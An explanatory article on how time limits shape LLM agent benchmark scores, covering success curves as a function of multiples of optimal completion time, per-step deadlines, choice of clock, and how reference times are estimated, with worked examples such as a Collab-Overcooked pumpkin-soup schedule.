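# Time limits in the evaluation of LLM agents: multiples of optimal completion time and per-step deadlines

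## How a time limit enters a success rate

An LLM agent is a large language model together with software that lets it act repeatedly in an environment, such as a code repository, a web browser or a simulated kitchen. The model reads the task and picks an action, the software carries out the action and puts the result into the model's next prompt, and the cycle repeats until something ends it. This software, called the harness, also builds the prompts and enforces the limits. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which turns the model into an agent, from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks, records what happens and grades the result. Either can enforce a time limit, so "harness" here can mean either one.

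A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for judging the results, and a run is one attempt at one task. A run is usually judged by the state in which the agent leaves the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent that books flights succeeds if the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what it told the customer. A model's output varies between runs, so an agent may succeed in 90% of its runs on one task and 50% on another. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, and leaderboards generally show the average over all tasks.

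### Why runs have to end

Agents do not reliably stop by themselves. According to *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing, or a command it issued can run for an extremely long time or hang forever. The software therefore lets an evaluator cap the time, the number of messages or model calls, the amount of text processed, or the money spent. It still grades a run that hits a cap, but nearly always as incorrect.

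Cost is the other reason. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, ran 36 models on the 500 software-repair tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They allowed each run at most 250 steps and two hours, and counted any run that went past two hours as unresolved. They excluded some strong model families, including DeepSeek, before any limit could affect their scores, because in pilot runs these models took so long per task that a full evaluation would have exceeded the budget.

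Evaluators can remove the time limit for special purposes. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents estimate and control their own runtime, removed the limits from 222 tasks in 18 benchmarks, so that the agent alone decided when it was done. When limits apply, a run can end because the agent declares itself finished or because the harness cuts it off, and the proportions differ greatly between models. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tests agents on deploying research artifacts, GPT-5.4-Mini ended 45 of its 51 runs itself, but only 3 of those 45 succeeded, so the time limit explains little of its low score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended 25 of its 51 runs itself and succeeded in 20 of them. Another 17 runs reached the time limit and 9 reached the maximum number of steps, and only 4 of these 26 succeeded, so the model's score might have been higher with looser limits. This uncertainty matters most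 for weak agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), their results there are dominated more by timeouts, meaning runs that the limit ended while the agent was still working, than by wrong answers.

### Limits on the task and limits on the decision

A whole-task limit is the time after which the harness stops a run. It may be a fixed number of seconds or hours, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, uses three limits for every task: 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. The limit may also depend on the task. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows one and a half times the shortest possible completion time.

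A per-step deadline applies to a single decision. Most test environments pause while the agent thinks, but those in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) advance at a fixed rate. If the agent has not supplied an action by the next timestep, the environment executes a default one. In Snake, the snake keeps moving in the same direction, and in the cooking game Overcooked, the cook stands idle. Some ordinary computer tasks also have per-step deadlines. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) mentions the prompt that a computer shows briefly while starting up and links that expire after a countdown, both of which can disappear before an agent acts.

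Exceeding the whole-task limit ends the run, whereas a late decision triggers a default action, which may do no harm or may send the agent into a wall. Late decisions can also use up the time allowed for the whole task. A cook who stands idle for ten timesteps because ten decisions came late has ten fewer in which to finish the dish. An agent that meets every per-step deadline can still run out of time by taking a roundabout route. The widely quoted "time horizon" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the independent AI evaluator METR, measures the length of tasks by the time human experts need for them and is not a limit on the agent.

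### The success curve

The effect of a whole-task limit on the success rate is simple to calculate. Let T\* be the optimal completion time, the shortest time in which the task can be completed, in the benchmark's unit of time. The completion ratio of a run is the time the agent took divided by T\*. If the shortest solution takes 20 timesteps and the agent takes 30, the completion ratio is 1.5. The ratio cannot be below 1 if T\* is the true optimum.

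If the harness stops every run at γ times T\*, where γ is the time multiple, a run that would have succeeded at a ratio of 1.8 succeeds when γ is 2 and times out when γ is 1.5. A flat limit works the same way, but its multiple varies by task. A two-hour limit is twelve times T\* if T\* is ten minutes, and twice T\* if T\* is an hour.

The success curve shows how the success rate changes with the time allowed, and a published score is normally one point on it. In a note on measures of capability, METR calls this point the score at fixed expenditure, where expenditure can mean time, text generated or money. METR considers the single point sufficient for most purposes if the curve levels off early. The point is much less informative if the score is still rising at high expenditure.

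*CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that look for faults in other programs, reports points on such a curve for seven models in three harnesses. The points are calculated from existing runs, at cutoffs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes. A run counts as a success only if the agent finished by the cutoff and its work passes, and each success rate is a share of all 300 tasks.

The curve has two ingredients, which one can separate as follows. Call p the probability that the agent ever succeeds, given as much time as it likes. Call F(γ) the share of its eventual successes whose completion ratio is at most γ. For a run to succeed under the limit, two things must be true of it: it is one of the runs that would eventually succeed, and it gets there in time. The first has probability p. Among the runs for which the first holds, the second has probability F(γ), by definition. The probability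 of both is the product, so the success rate under the limit is

S(γ) = p × F(γ).

F is 0 below γ = 1, never decreases as γ grows, and approaches 1, so S rises towards p and never exceeds it. Because p measures eventual success and F measures speed, a single published percentage mixes the two. A score of 40% may come from an agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks, all within the limit, or from one that would eventually succeed on 80% but finishes only half of those in time.

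The formula holds only if the agent behaves the same whatever the limit. METR states a closely related condition for comparing points along one long run with separate runs of different lengths: each run may depend only on its past, not on what the agent expects to come. An agent that knows its limit may plan differently for an hour than for a day, in which case p and F change with γ. The CheckerBench cutoffs can be read as the scores that agents would have reached under those limits only if the same condition holds.

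The derivation treats every timeout as a failure, but a run can time out and still pass if the benchmark grades whatever state the agent leaves behind. In DeployBench, 7 of the 16 timed-out runs of GPT-5.3-Codex passed. In such cases the completion ratio has to use the time at which the work became good enough to pass, which may be well before the agent would have declared itself done.

We cannot observe p directly, because every experiment ends. If an experiment's longest runs stop at twice the optimal completion time, the data show the curve only up to γ = 2, not whether it would stay flat or rise after that. An evaluator who sees 40% at that point needs completion times or longer runs to tell the fast agent from the slow one.

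*Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013) addresses the same problem for search programs that never return a wrong solution but take a random amount of time to find a right one. It recommends estimating the whole distribution of running times, because the distribution gives the probability of success under any time limit, while an average running time is basically meaningless once there is a hard limit. Agents are a close parallel, except that an agent can also fail by stopping early with a wrong answer, and more time would not help that run.

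Hoos and Stützle also warn about averaging over tasks. The formula still holds for the average if p and F refer to all runs combined, but the resulting curve may not resemble that of any single task. They tested a search program on 100 logic puzzles. On each puzzle, the time already spent had almost no effect on the chance of success in the next step, so restarting gained nothing. Yet the averaged curve suggested that the best time to restart was after about 750 steps, a cutoff that favoured the easy puzzles at the expense of the hard ones.

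### Two agents, three limits

An invented example shows how much a success rate can depend on γ. Agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks, always within 1.4 times the optimal time. Agent B is slower but eventually succeeds on 85%. Of those successes, 40% come within 1.5 times the optimal time, 70% within 2 times and all within 3 times. Neither agent changes its behavior in response to the limit.

| Time multiple γ | Agent A: p × F(γ) | Agent B: p × F(γ) |
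|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% × 100% = 60% | 85% × 40% = 34% |
| 2 | 60% × 100% = 60% | 85% × 70% = 59.5% |
| 3 | 60% × 100% = 60% | 85% × 100% = 85% |

At γ = 1.5 agent A leads agent B by 26 points, and at γ = 3 it trails by 25. At γ = 2 the two are half a point apart, which is far less than chance variation in a benchmark of a few hundred runs. Agent B draws level just past twice the optimal time, when the limit admits 60/85, or about 71%, of its successes. The agents are the same in every row of the table, so the choice of limit determines which one ranks first.

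Hoos and Stützle show this with two real search programs, plotting each one's probability of solving the same problem against the number of steps. One program improves quickly but levels off at a success probability of about 9%, while the other starts slowly and approaches certainty. The curves cross at about 120 steps, so under a shorter limit the program that will mostly fail looks better. They write that when two such curves cross, the outcome of the comparison "depends entirely on the cutoff time".

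The strict limit in the example counts slow successes as failures. Of every 100 runs by agent B at γ = 1.5, 34 succeed, 15 would have failed anyway, and 51 would have succeeded if the harness had not stopped them. A reader who sees only the 34% would think B is much the weaker agent. Zhou and colleagues found the same effect in recorded runs when they simulated a scheme that tries a small, cheap model first and hands the task to a large one if the small one fails or runs out of time. With very short timeouts, the scheme often stopped the small model on tasks it would otherwise have completed.

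This is a fault only if the evaluator wanted to know what an agent can do with more time. TML-Bench uses three time budgets because it treats producing a fast baseline and improving a solution step by step as different capabilities. Someone who needs a fast baseline has good reason to prefer agent A.

The generous limit, by contrast, may credit success that no user would wait for. At γ = 3, 25.5 of agent B's 85 points come from runs that took more than twice as long as necessary. The value of those runs depends on whether someone is waiting for the result. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the large model alone took 41.6 minutes per task on average, and the scheme with a two-hour timeout for the small model took 84.5. They consider such delays acceptable for work that a programmer delegates and reviews later, but unsuitable for pair programming, where someone waits for each reply.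 Hoos and Stützle account for such differences with a function U(t), which gives the value, between 0 and 1, of a solution that arrives after time t. A hard limit is the special case in which U is 1 up to the limit and 0 afterwards, which matches few users' preferences.

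## Choosing what counts as time

Before setting a time limit, a benchmark designer has to decide what to count as time. The units in use are environment timesteps or actions, generated tokens, wall-clock seconds, and seconds of active work. They differ mainly in how they treat thinking and waiting. An agent that reasons for ten minutes before every move takes a lot of wall-clock time but may need few timesteps, and an agent waiting in a provider's queue uses wall-clock time without doing any work. T\* has to be in the same unit as the limit.

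### Timesteps and actions

When a simulated environment waits for the agent to act, each action advances it by one timestep. A limit in timesteps therefore counts every move, including detours, but not the thinking between moves. An agent that writes ten thousand words before a move uses no more timesteps than one that writes ten. The count does not depend on the computer used, and anyone can check it by replaying the actions.

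For agents that work on ordinary computers, the nearest equivalent is a limit on actions or model calls. Software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts model calls, or "turns", separately from messages, because one turn often produces several messages, such as the model's reply and the results of the commands in that reply.

The agent and its harness partly determine how much work fits into one action. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, describe an interface that lets an agent send several shell commands in one turn. With Claude models, this interface shifted effort from exchanges with the computer to reasoning, which a limit on actions does not count.

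### Generated tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and a language model writes its output one token at a time. When time is measured in tokens, longer thinking therefore uses more time. The three games in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, which together form the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, advance by one timestep whenever the agent has generated a fixed number of tokens. Experimenters set the time pressure by choosing 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens per timestep.

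The gym's designers justify this with a simple model of how long generation takes. If N is the number of tokens generated and TPOT is the time per output token, then the decoding time, which is the time the model spends writing, is

T = N × TPOT.

The formula leaves out the time the model takes to read its prompt, which is negligible when the output is long. TPOT, unlike N, depends on the hardware. If a game advanced every 60 seconds, the same model would get 7,200 tokens per timestep on a server that produces 120 tokens a second, and 1,200 on a server that produces 20. When the game advances every 8,000 tokens instead, the model gets the same token budget on both servers, so a laboratory with slow machines can reproduce results from fast ones.

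The designers checked the formula against real time. They ran the games through DeepSeek's official API and fitted a straight line to total runtime against tokens generated. Each token took 0.0473 seconds, and the number of tokens accounted for 99.86% of the variation in runtime. They also let the games advance every six minutes of real time, roughly what DeepSeek needs to generate 8,000 tokens, and their proposed agent design still came first in all three games.

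This is good evidence for long runs without tools. The fitted line also has a constant term that the formula lacks: 334.55 seconds, or the time for about 7,000 tokens. Over 100 timesteps of 8,000 tokens each, the constant adds less than 1%. If it also applies to short runs, the formula would badly underestimate the time for a run of a few thousand tokens.

When tokens measure time, an evaluation also needs a rule for counting tokens that models generate in parallel. The gym's best design runs two models at once, and the main experiments assume that each has its own capacity, so tokens generated simultaneously are not added together. When the two models had to take turns using the capacity of one, the design's score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in the road-crossing game Freeway but rose slightly in Snake.

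The designers warn that comparisons between different models may be unfair under this clock, because models differ in architecture and in their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If one tokenizer cuts a chain of reasoning into 1,000 tokens and another cuts the same text into 1,300, the clock counts 30% more time for the model with the second tokenizer. Architecture matters because a small model may generate each token much faster than a large one, and the token clock doesn't measure that difference. The designers intend the gym for comparing ways of building an agent around one model or model family.

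An evaluator must also decide which tokens to count. An agent's prompt usually contains the history of the run, so the model rereads much of the same text every turn. UK AISI's software counts everything the model reads and writes unless the evaluator restricts the limit to output tokens, which include the model's reasoning and do not grow with the history. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each run 5 million weighted tokens as well as 10 hours. Compared with a newly read token, an output token counts twice as much and one the provider has stored from an earlier request counts one-tenth as much. These weights reflect what the tokens cost, so the allowance limits spending more than time.

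Once an agent uses tools, even output tokens are a poor measure of time. *Timely Machine* (2026) writes total time as the sum of generation time and tool time over all steps, and only generation time grows with the number of tokens. A command that starts an hour of computation might therefore use only twenty tokens of a token limit.

Output tokens and elapsed time can rank systems in opposite orders. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the model Qwen3.5-27B, working on competition mathematics in the harness OpenCode, generated 24.6% fewer output tokens per attempt than when it answered directly without tools, but took 49.6% longer. On science questions, another model in another harness used more tokens but took less time than when it answered directly. The recorded times include delays in serving the model and scheduling the work, so tools may not explain the whole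 difference.

### Wall-clock time

A wall-clock limit counts all the time until the harness stops the run, including thinking, commands, downloads, queues and failed requests. It is the easiest limit to enforce, and it matches what a waiting user experiences, but the agent controls only part of that time.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses log timestamps to divide each run's time between generation and tools. Tools took between 54% and 73% of the time, depending on the model, so the limit mostly restricted how much code an agent could run. Qwen-35B generated about 127 tokens a second and spent 30% of its time on generation. On a server half as fast, an identical run would take 30% longer, which could make a successful run time out.

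Terminal-Bench 2 limits time and memory for each of its 89 tasks. Gupta and colleagues point out that installing software, waiting for the model provider and repeating failed requests all count toward the same time limit as solving the problem. Judging from their logs, lost time had two main causes. The first is that the provider has too little capacity for all the runs in progress, so responses slow down and requests fail. The second is that evaluators often run several tasks on one machine. The tasks then share its network connection, which slows the downloads that nearly every task needs.

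They also ran 13 models on the benchmark with and without the limits, five times each. Removing the time and memory limits together raised pass@1, the success rate with one attempt per task, by roughly 5 to 10 points, though gains for individual models varied more widely, from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2-Codex led GPT-5.2 by 69% to 63% with the limits and trailed it by 74% to 75% without them, but margins of error of four to five points leave the reversal uncertain.

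Most of the gains came from a handful of tasks, such as training a text classifier, that agents solved reliably without the limits but repeatedly timed out on with them. The gains cannot all be attributed to poor infrastructure, because extra time also helps an agent that works slowly on a perfect connection. The experiment also removed the time and memory limits together, so it cannot separate their effects.

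Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a similar figure that has even less to do with time. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the setups that gave each container, the sealed-off environment in which a task runs, the most and the least computing resources. Anthropic also observed informally that success rates seemed to fluctuate with the time of day, probably because latency, the delay before a model responds, increases when API traffic is heavy or something has gone wrong. It has not measured the size of this effect, but suggests running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days to average it out. It notes that a model provider can reserve hardware for its own tests, which outside evaluators cannot easily do.

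### Active time

An evaluator can measure time in seconds but stop the clock while the agent waits for something outside its control. *CheckerBench* gives each run 50 minutes of "active generation" time. The clock runs during model responses and tool execution, including repeated attempts to repair a faulty program. It stops while the run queues for the model's API or for computing capacity, during maintenance pauses, and during verification of the finished work. The cutoffs on the benchmark's success curve, from 10 to 50 minutes, also count only active generation time.

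*DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark on designing decomposition algorithms, reports times by a similar rule. It adds up the recorded durations of a run's stages and leaves out user pauses and waits for scheduling or for a provider's usage limits. Some stages ran in parallel, so the total differs from the elapsed time.

UK AISI's software can enforce a limit of this kind, called a working limit. It excludes time spent waiting for a connection to the model or a person's approval, as well as time spent on failed requests and the pauses before retries. If one part of the agent waits while another runs a command, that time still counts toward the limit. Overlapping waits are subtracted only once, and working time never exceeds total elapsed time.

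Active time removes only some of the effects of infrastructure. A slow server still delays every response, and a slow download still counts toward the limit because installing software is tool execution. The exclusions also depend on what the harness can observe. Some providers do not report how long a successful request took, and UK AISI's working time then includes any retries by the software that sends the request. Working time can also be too low, because it leaves out background processes that continue during a wait. A run can therefore last much longer than its working limit, and the manual advises evaluators always to set a wall-clock limit as well. Its example sets limits of 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes of wall-clock time.

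### One run under each clock

Suppose an agent completes a task in 40 decisions. For each decision, it generates 600 tokens and then runs a command for 6 seconds. It also spends a total of 3 minutes in queues and on failed requests. The table compares this run at serving speeds of 120 tokens a second, close to the speed of Qwen-35B above, and 20 tokens a second, close to that of DeepSeek's API in the gym's check. The agent makes the same decisions at both speeds.

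Generating 24,000 tokens takes 200 seconds on the fast server and 1,200 on the slow one. The commands take 240 seconds on either.

| Clock | What it adds up | At 120 tokens a second | At 20 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | decisions | 40 | 40 |
| Generated tokens | 40 × 600 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Active time | generation and commands | 7 min 20 s | 24 min |
| Wall-clock time | generation, commands and waiting | 10 min 20 s | 27 min |

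With a 15-minute limit, the run succeeds on the fast server and times out on the slow one, whether the limit applies to active or wall-clock time. With an 8-minute limit, the run on the fast server succeeds if the limit applies to active time but times out if it applies to wall-clock time. Without queues or failed requests, it would succeed either way.

An agent's active time can rise sharply without changing its action count or its token count. In the example, if the agent thinks ten times as long before each decision, it still takes 40 actions, but its active time on the fast server rises from 7 minutes to 37. If instead each command takes a minute, the agent still generates 24,000 tokens, but its active time rises to 43 minutes.

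A limit on all tokens, read and written, disadvantages agents that work in many small steps, because the model rereads the growing history at each decision. Suppose the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each decision adds 1,000 to the history. Over 40 decisions, the model reads 860,000 tokens and writes 24,000. With 80 decisions of the same size, the total almost quadruples, from 884,000 to about 3.4 million.

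### Matching the clock to the question

Measuring time in timesteps or actions works well for testing whether an agent can find an efficient plan when the environment pauses while it thinks. It is a poor choice for comparing agents that differ greatly in how long they think, because it ignores thinking time and so gives the biggest advantage to the agent that thinks longest.

Output tokens are better for testing whether one agent design uses thinking more efficiently than another, provided both use the same model and spend little time on tools. For different models doing ordinary computer work, active time is usually the fairest choice, with a looser wall-clock limit as a backstop. The evaluator should also record serving speed, because measuring active time gives an advantage to models on fast servers. That advantage misleads a researcher comparing the models themselves but is useful to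 a customer choosing between services.

Someone who needs to know whether an agent will finish before a meeting should measure wall-clock time, using the same provider and machines as the real work, and repeat the test at different times of day. If the main concern is cost, a limit on weighted tokens or money is more direct than a time limit.

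## Finding the optimal completion time

A limit of 1.5 times the optimal completion time, T\*, is only as accurate as the estimate of T\*. Benchmark designers can compute T\* with a search program, write out the best sequence of actions by hand, or time people doing the task. Some skip T\* and base the limit on how long earlier runs took. An exact search can prove that no faster solution exists, whereas a time achieved by a person or an agent gives only an upper bound on T\*.

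### A worked case: pumpkin soup

For Collab-Overcooked, Sun and colleagues annotated the best action sequences, which they call referential action trajectories, by hand for all 30 tasks. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work in separate parts of a kitchen and can pass things to each other only across a counter. Alice has the chopping board, ingredients and dishes, while Bob has the oven, pot and delivery point.

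In the task "Baked Pumpkin Soup", Alice cuts a pumpkin into slices. Bob bakes the slices for three timesteps, cooks them in the pot for another three, fills a dish and delivers it. The annotation lists seven actions for Alice and nine for Bob, but not when each happens. Suppose that every action takes one timestep, that walking takes none, and that baking and cooking each run for the three timesteps after Bob starts them. The fastest schedule is then as follows.

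| Timesteps | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | takes a pumpkin, puts it on the board, cuts it, picks up the slices, puts them on the counter | waits |
| 6–7 | takes a dish, puts it on the counter | picks up the slices, puts them in the oven |
| 8 | has finished | starts the oven |
| 9–11 | | waits for the oven |
| 12–14 | | takes out the slices, puts them in the pot, starts the pot |
| 15–17 | | picks up the dish, then waits for the pot |
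| 18–19 | | fills the dish, delivers it |

The soup takes 19 timesteps. Adding the two lists gives 16, because the sum leaves out six timesteps of baking and cooking. It also includes three actions that add no time, because Alice fetches the dish and puts it down while Bob is getting the slices into the oven, and Bob picks the dish up while the pot is cooking. Bob's list alone gives 9, which leaves out the cooking and the five timesteps he spends waiting for Alice.

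To show that 19 is the optimum, one can look for the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ParaCook*, a benchmark for planning parallel work in a kitchen, describe a task as a graph of subtasks. Some subtasks u must finish before another subtask v can start, and d(u, v) is the minimum wait between the two. If t(u) is the time that u takes, the earliest possible start of v is

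s(v) = max [s(u) + t(u) + d(u, v)],

where the maximum runs over all subtasks u that must come before v. No schedule can finish before the longest chain does. For the soup, this chain contains Alice's first five actions, all of Bob's except picking up the dish, and the two delays: 5 + 8 + 6 = 19. The schedule in the table achieves this, so nothing faster exists. In other tasks the optimum can exceed the longest chain, because two subtasks may need the same cook or the same oven at the same time.

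The completion time also depends on the order of actions. If Alice fetched the dish before the pumpkin, the same 16 actions would take 21 timesteps. The rules for counting matter too. If the timestep in which Bob starts the oven or the pot counts as the first of the three, the total falls to 17, and any walking adds to it. A designer should therefore replay the annotated sequence in the environment and read the time from its clock rather than count the lines in a list.

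### What annotators can miss

Collab-Overcooked suits hand annotation unusually well because its tasks are recipes with a fixed order of steps, and the five tasks at each difficulty level use the same workflow with different ingredients. The pumpkin soup has a single best sequence, but other recipes have several, for instance because the cooks can prepare two ingredients in either order.

Sun and colleagues warn that this does not carry over to environments with highly complex states and actions. In practice, annotators there can list only representative sequences, not every good one, which may bias the evaluation. The bias is worse for the benchmark's other metrics, which compare an agent's actions with the references, than for its time limit, because a missing sequence distorts the limit only if it is shorter than all the listed ones. Annotators can rarely rule that out in a complex environment.

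*OSWorld-Human* (2025) attempts to find the optimum for ordinary computer work, using hand-made "optimal" trajectories for all 369 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. A second person checked the trajectories, which should catch wasted clicks, but two people can easily overlook the same keyboard shortcut. *OSWorld-Human* also includes trajectories that group actions an agent could send after a single call to the model. The trajectory used to set a limit has to match how the agent sends actions. For example, if 12 single actions form 5 groups, a limit of 18 steps is 1.5 times the optimum for an agent that sends one action at a time and 3.6 times the optimum for one that sends groups.

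### Computing the optimum

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) used one called K\* to find the optimal plans for its tasks, none of which needed more than eight steps. Search becomes much harder when actions have delayed effects. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Robotouille*, a cooking simulator that stops runs at 1.5 times the optimal number of steps, estimate how much harder. If a kitchen without delays has |S| possible states, then n timers with a delay of d timesteps each increase the number to

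|S| × (d + 1)ⁿ,

because each timer can have any value from 0 to d. Four items that each cook for 3 timesteps multiply the number of states by 4⁴ = 256. Robotouille also shuffles the kitchen and adds objects to create ten versions of each task, which can have different optimal paths. One annotated sequence per task would not be enough.

Zhang and colleagues obtained provably optimal schedules only for abstract versions of their tasks, which include subtasks, durations and dependencies but leave out the kitchen. The best models' schedules for these versions took 1% to 7% longer than the optimum. In the full kitchen, a subtask's duration also depends on where the cook was before, and the researchers consider a complete formal description extremely difficult to write.

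A planner finds the optimal completion time for the task as it is described. If the description leaves out the time spent walking, the reference time will be too short, and no agent may be able to meet the limit based on it. A reference time taken from a sequence of actions that someone has carried out in the real environment cannot be too short, because the task has been completed in that time.

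### Timing people

Where they had no proven optimum, Zhang and colleagues compared the models with people. People completed all the orders, while GPT-5 completed 57% of the hard ones. GPT-5's successful runs on hard orders took about 14% longer on average than people's, relative to a preset maximum for each order. This average covers only successes, so it may reflect the easier of the hard orders. The comparison also doesn't show how close people came to the optimum.

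Human completion times depend on the testers' experience and on whether the designer uses the fastest time or a typical one. An agent can also find a shorter route that no tester noticed. For this reason, ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games whose rules the player must discover, caps the credit for beating the human baseline. It gives the example of a 2-action exploit in a level with a baseline of 20 actions.

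### The effect of a wrong reference

Let T' be the estimate of the optimal time and T\* the true value. The harness stops a run at γ × T', so the real multiple is

γ × T' / T\*.

If the reference is 20% too long, an intended multiple of 1.5 is really 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. If it is 10% too short, the real multiple is 1.35, and if it is a third too short, the real multiple is 1, so only a flawless run can succeed. The table applies the formula to the pumpkin soup.

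| How the designer estimates the time | T' | Limit at γ = 1.5 | Real multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's list alone | 9 | 13.5 | 0.71 |
| Both lists added | 16 | 24 | 1.26 |
| Fastest schedule | 19 | 28.5 | 1.50 |
| Both lists and the delays, nothing in parallel | 22 | 33 | 1.74 |

With the limit from Bob's list, even a perfect agent would score zero. An error in the reference time also throws off completion ratios by the same factor. If the reference is 20% too long, a run with an apparent ratio of 1.5 took 1.8 times the optimal time.

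Overestimating the optimal time by the same proportion on every task would do little harm, since it has the same effect as choosing a larger γ. But the error probably grows with task length, because a longer sequence of actions has more places where time could be saved and the saving missed. Long tasks then get looser limits than short ones, which makes agents appear to handle long tasks better than they do.

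A completion ratio below 1 proves that the reference time is too long. The designer can then adopt the faster time as the reference and use the logs of old runs to apply the shorter limit to them, provided the agents did not adapt to the old limit. A reference time that is too short is harder to correct, because the logs do not show what the stopped runs would have done next.

Rounding has a similar effect on very short tasks. Steps come in whole numbers, so if the optimum is 3 steps, a limit of 4.5 allows the same runs as a limit of 4, and the real multiple is 1.33, or 1.67 if the limit is rounded up to 5. With γ = 1.25, tasks of two or three steps have no spare step unless the designer rounds up. This matters for a benchmark like *Scaling LLM Planning*, where optimal plans have at most eight steps. The rounding error in the multiple is always smaller than 1/T\*, which is about 0.01 for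 Robotouille's longest task (82 steps). Adding a fixed number of spare steps to every limit would protect the short tasks and barely affect the long ones.

### Time for finding out

Even a correct optimum can be out of reach for an agent that does not know what the annotator or planner knew, so the time multiple has to cover necessary exploration as well as mistakes. Suppose an ingredient is in one of five cupboards, chosen at random. Opening a cupboard takes one timestep, and the rest of the task takes four. The optimum with full knowledge is 5 timesteps, but an agent that has to search needs between 5 and 9, and 7 on average. At a time multiple of γ = 1.5, the limit is 7.5 timesteps, which leaves time to open three cupboards, so no agent can succeed in more than 60% of runs. At γ = 1.8, the limit is 9 timesteps, and an agent that searches without mistakes always succeeds.

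In Collab-Overcooked, agents must communicate because only one of them knows the recipe. In one example, Bob asks Alice to fetch an apple and put it on the counter. If Alice has to wait for a similar request before fetching the pumpkin, each timestep she waits delays the soup by one timestep, because her first five actions are all part of the longest chain. Bob could wait five timesteps for instructions without delaying the soup. At γ = 1.5, the two agents have nine spare timesteps to cover both misunderstandings and errors.

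Robotouille gives the agent the full state of the kitchen and a list of valid actions. On the tasks without cooking delays, 26 of GPT-4o's 47 successful runs matched the optimum.

Websites require more exploration. *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) divides the number of steps in each successful run by the length of a human reference. Operator, OpenAI's web agent, explored sites extensively and averaged 2.6 times the reference length, taking up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. Other agents committed to one approach early and averaged about 1.0, but tended to get stuck in dead ends. A limit of 1.5 times the reference length would probably have stopped many of Operator's successful runs while allowing most of the other agents' to finish.

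A reference time taken from people who are seeing a task for the first time includes time they spent working out what to do. A multiple of 1.5 on that time is therefore more generous than the same multiple on a sequence written by someone who knows the environment.

### Limits based on earlier runs

For many tasks, such as writing a report from a folder of records, nobody can say what the shortest possible time is. Wang and Huang (2026) compared five harnesses on 18 such tasks in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, using small models on one computer. They set each limit at 1.3 times the longest completed run for the same task and model in an earlier round of experiments, with a minimum of 10 minutes and a maximum of 120. When fewer than three earlier runs had completed, they used a default of 20 to 45 minutes, depending on the model, plus 30 minutes for long tasks.

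Each task has its own time limit because completion times vary so much between tasks. With the model Granite 4.2, the longest completed run took 3.9 minutes on one task and 50.5 minutes on another. The limit is 1.3 times the longest completed run, with a minimum of 10 minutes, so these two tasks have limits of 10 minutes and about 66 minutes.

The factor of 1.3 usually allows far more time than Collab-Overcooked's 1.5, because it multiplies the time of the slowest completed run instead of the fastest possible one. If the optimum is 2 minutes and the slowest run took 20, the limit is 26 minutes, or 13 times the optimum. A slow model also gets more time than a fast one on the same task. The limit is therefore fair for comparing harnesses that use the same model, which was the purpose of the study, but it hides differences in speed between models.

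Limits of this kind also depend on the earlier experiments. The longest of thirty runs will usually be longer than the longest of three, and if those experiments had their own time limit, slower successes are missing from the record. A completed run may also have failed. In the main experiment, 85 runs exited normally without producing any of the required files. If such runs count as completed, an agent that worked for an hour without success can set the limit for all the others. Even with these limits, 58 of the 360 runs ran out of time with some of the required files already written.

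A time limit based on earlier runs works well for stopping stuck agents. An evaluator who uses one should publish it in minutes for each task and model, since readers could easily mistake "1.3 times" for a multiple of the optimal completion time.

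## Choosing the multiple of the optimal time

A designer who knows the optimal completion time, T\*, still has to choose what multiple of it to allow. The cooking benchmarks Collab-Overcooked and Robotouille both stop a run at 1.5 times the optimum. If the optimum is 20 steps, an agent has ten spare steps, which is plenty if it makes occasional mistakes but too few if it needs two attempts at most steps.

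### How Collab-Overcooked arrived at 1.5

Collab-Overcooked divides its 30 tasks evenly into six levels by the number of collaborative actions they require. Sun and colleagues tested ten models and ran each task ten times with each model, so a model's score on a level comes from 50 runs. In the main experiment, the time limit was γ × T\*, with γ = 1.5. The table gives the success rates for three of the models.

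| Level | Collaborative actions required | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| 2 | 5 | 86% | 76% | 42% |
| 3 | 7 | 68% | 56% | 22% |
| 4 | 9 | 34% | 22% | 6% |
| 5 | 12 | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| 6 | 17 | 4% | 6% | 0% |

These models date from 2024, so we can infer little about current agents from their scores. The experiment is still useful because Sun and colleagues also tested other time multiples and explained their choice.

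They ran GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B at γ = 1, 1.5 and 2. GPT-4o failed most tasks at γ = 1, where a single wasted timestep on the critical path means failure. They report that it completed most tasks at level 4 and below at both γ = 1.5 and γ = 2. A larger γ did not significantly improve Llama's success rates on the harder tasks.

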